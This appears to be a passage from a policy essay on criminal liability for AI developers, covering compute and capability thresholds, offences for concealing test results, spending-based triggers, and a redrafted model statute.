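A legislature can also keep an exact threshold but reserve criminal penalties for developers well past it. German law on drink-driving works roughly this way. Drivers with 0.05% alcohol in their blood face an administrative fine. At 0.11%, courts treat them as unfit to drive without further proof and convict them of a crime. Between the two figures, prosecutors need other evidence of unfitness, such as swerving. The Federal Court of Justice set the higher figure in 1990 by taking 0.10% as the point of unfitness and adding 0.01% for measurement error.

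For compute, civil duties could begin at 10^26 FLOP and criminal liability at 1.3×10^26. A developer whose estimate is below 10^26, and accurate to within the European Commission's 30% margin, could not have reached the criminal threshold. The hypothetical developer would also stay below that threshold if a court counted repeated calculations, because its total would rise only to 1.2×10^26.

A margin for capability is harder to choose. Suppose civil duties began when a model solved half of the dangerous tasks, and criminal liability began at 70%. On a 40-task test, a model that would solve exactly half of the whole class would have less than a 1% chance of reaching the criminal threshold (28 tasks). But the invented model's score rose from 42.5% to 65% when testers used better elicitation, and another method might have raised it to 75%. No statistical formula can determine how large a margin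 to leave for undiscovered methods.

A developer near the upper threshold could be just as unsure which side it was on, but civil law would already require it to take precautions. If the criminal law required the same precautions, a developer that took them would be safe from prosecution on either side of the threshold. One that ignored them would have little basis for claiming it had no warning.

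A margin does not require a prior decision by officials, so it can apply from the moment of release. However, a company may treat the criminal threshold as the real limit and regard civil penalties as a cost of doing business. Legislators could reduce this risk by making civil penalties rise with turnover.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a trivial violation or technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This margin would suit a mistake in a report better than the release of a dangerous model, which could do a great deal of harm in that time.

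### Punishing false test results

An offence of falsifying or hiding test results gives very clear notice, provided the law specifies which results the developer must keep and report. A developer knows when it has altered a score, even though it may be unsure which tier its model falls into.

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how an offence can be based on deception. The company fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and reduced pollution during the test. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States to fraud, obstruction of justice and making false statements, and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. It could not claim that the pollution limits were too vague, because the case depended mainly on its deception.

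Clause 19 of the British draft makes it an offence to give false or misleading information, or to destroy or hide records, with the intention of concealing information relevant to the Act. The maximum sentence is two years. But the offence covers only information that clauses 12 and 13 require. Clause 12 concerns suppliers of computing power. Clause 13 concerns precautions and does not expressly require developers to report test scores, so a developer that invented a score might not commit this offence unless the minister's regulations added that duty. Lying to an inspector would probably count as obstruction, which has the same maximum sentence.

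The easiest way for a developer to evade a concealment offence is not to test, so the offence needs a duty to test alongside it. The law should also require developers to disclose the results of every relevant test, not only the lowest score. Outside auditors make hiding results harder. Another federal bill would require developers to report potential hazards that government-licensed auditors found, or pay $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A legislature could add a criminal penalty for knowingly hiding such a finding.

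This offence mainly helps officials get accurate information soon enough to give an order, but it does nothing to stop an honest developer from releasing a dangerous model.

### Triggers based on the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes putting duties on large developers instead of particular models. Its sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The paper does not propose a criminal offence, but a legislature could use the same spending threshold for one.

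If the duty depends on spending, a company can work out its own spending before it trains anything, and a new elicitation method cannot change the figure. A spending trigger also gives the company no reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability trigger would.

Their approach also makes it less important to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. A covered company might have to report at regular intervals on any major new ability in any of its models, and to report major decisions between those dates. It would not have to decide whether a small update had created a separate model with its own duties.

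The sample wording is still somewhat vague because spending counts only if it goes towards models with a broad range of abilities and reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence includes a similar comparison with people. The vagueness does less harm here because a company spending billions on general-purpose chatbots would have trouble denying that it aimed to build such models, but a company that built robots or designed drugs might really be unsure whether its spending counted.

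A developer could try to evade the threshold by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, as in banking and labour law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. Genuine changes in size are harder to prevent. In France, many more companies have 49 employees than 50, because several labour laws begin to apply at 50.

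The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year from a covered model, meaning one whose computing would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. A company that had spent billions on a model but had only just begun to sell it would be outside the law, as would one that used its model only internally. Falling cloud prices could also take an unchanged model out of the law unless officials updated the definition, which they would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

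Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a size trigger may miss smaller companies once dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, and say they have no very good answer. Criminal law has a further difficulty, which also arises in Italy. If the crime were "failing to take adequate precautions", a large developer would know that it had a duty but be unsure how to fulfil it.

### The case against making certainty the main aim

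A clear rule can still be a poor safety rule, because a company that knows the exact threshold can design its model to stay just below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to do this with training compute. They also give an example of a threshold that soon failed to cover a capable model. In September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which improved their answers by spending more time on each question. The smaller model outperformed many leading models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold.

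Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, add that detailed rules quickly become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. A developer that had run every test on an official list could feel entitled to ignore a danger the list missed. Broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe, adapt more easily but leave companies less sure what to do.

The broad duty can stay in civil law, and criminal penalties can be reserved for conduct that the law can define more exactly. Britain regulates financial firms in roughly this way. Regulators can impose a large fine on a firm that breaks a broad principle, such as the duty to act with due skill, care and diligence. Running a regulated business without permission, or deliberately misleading investors, can lead to prison. An AI regulator could likewise fine a developer for careless testing even if the developer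 stayed just below every threshold.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with broad principles, under close supervision, and moving towards detailed rules as officials learn more. They assume that the largest developers can cope with some uncertainty, an assumption that is more reasonable for fines than for prison sentences. In Europe, large fines must also be foreseeable if they count as criminal under the *Engel* criteria, which would limit how vague legislators could make the civil duty.

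Fines may be too weak to deter a company that expects enormous profits from being first. Orders are useful in such cases because they do not depend on an exact threshold. Officials can apply a broad standard to a model that nobody foresaw, and the developer still receives a specific instruction before it can commit a crime.

### The invented statute, redrafted

The following version combines official orders with an offence of concealment:

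> A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must test it by the AI Institute's published methods. It must send the Institute every result it has from tests for dangerous abilities, before or after release, and may not release the model until 30 days after sending the first results. If the Institute reasonably believes that the model can, by any method known at the time, solve at least half of a published class of dangerous tasks, it may designate the model as tier 2 in a written notice that gives its reasons and specifies precautions. A developer commits an offence if, knowing of the notice, it releases the model without those precautions, or still offers it without them seven days after receiving the notice. It also commits an offence if it knowingly gives the Institute a false result or conceals a result from it. Any other breach carries a civil penalty.

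| Event | Original statute | Redrafted statute |
|---|---|---|
| The developer estimates its compute at 9×10^25 FLOP | It may be in tier 2 if the estimate is slightly too low | It must test and report, because it is far above 10^25 |
| The model scores 17 out of 40 | The release may be a crime, depending on what "succeeds" means | The developer reports the score and may release after 30 days, unless it receives a notice |
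| Testers get a score of 26 six months later | The score may prove that the release was a crime | The release remains lawful, but the developer must report the score once it has it |
| The Institute then puts the model in tier 2 | There is no such procedure | The developer has seven days to add precautions or withdraw the model |
| The developer hides the score of 26 | Hiding it is not a separate offence | Hiding it is a crime |

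The compute threshold is lower, but a developer that crosses it only has to test its model, report the results and wait. The difficult question of elicitation remains, but the Institute has to answer it, and a developer that disagrees can ask a court to review the notice instead of waiting to be prosecuted. The public bears the risk during the six months when nobody knows about the hidden ability.

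Under the redraft, a company that never tested its model and published the parameters on the first day would face only a civil penalty, and a later notice could not recall the copies. Legislators could close this serious gap by making it a crime to release a model knowing that it required testing and had not been tested. A developer can be sure of both facts, at least when its compute is far above the threshold.
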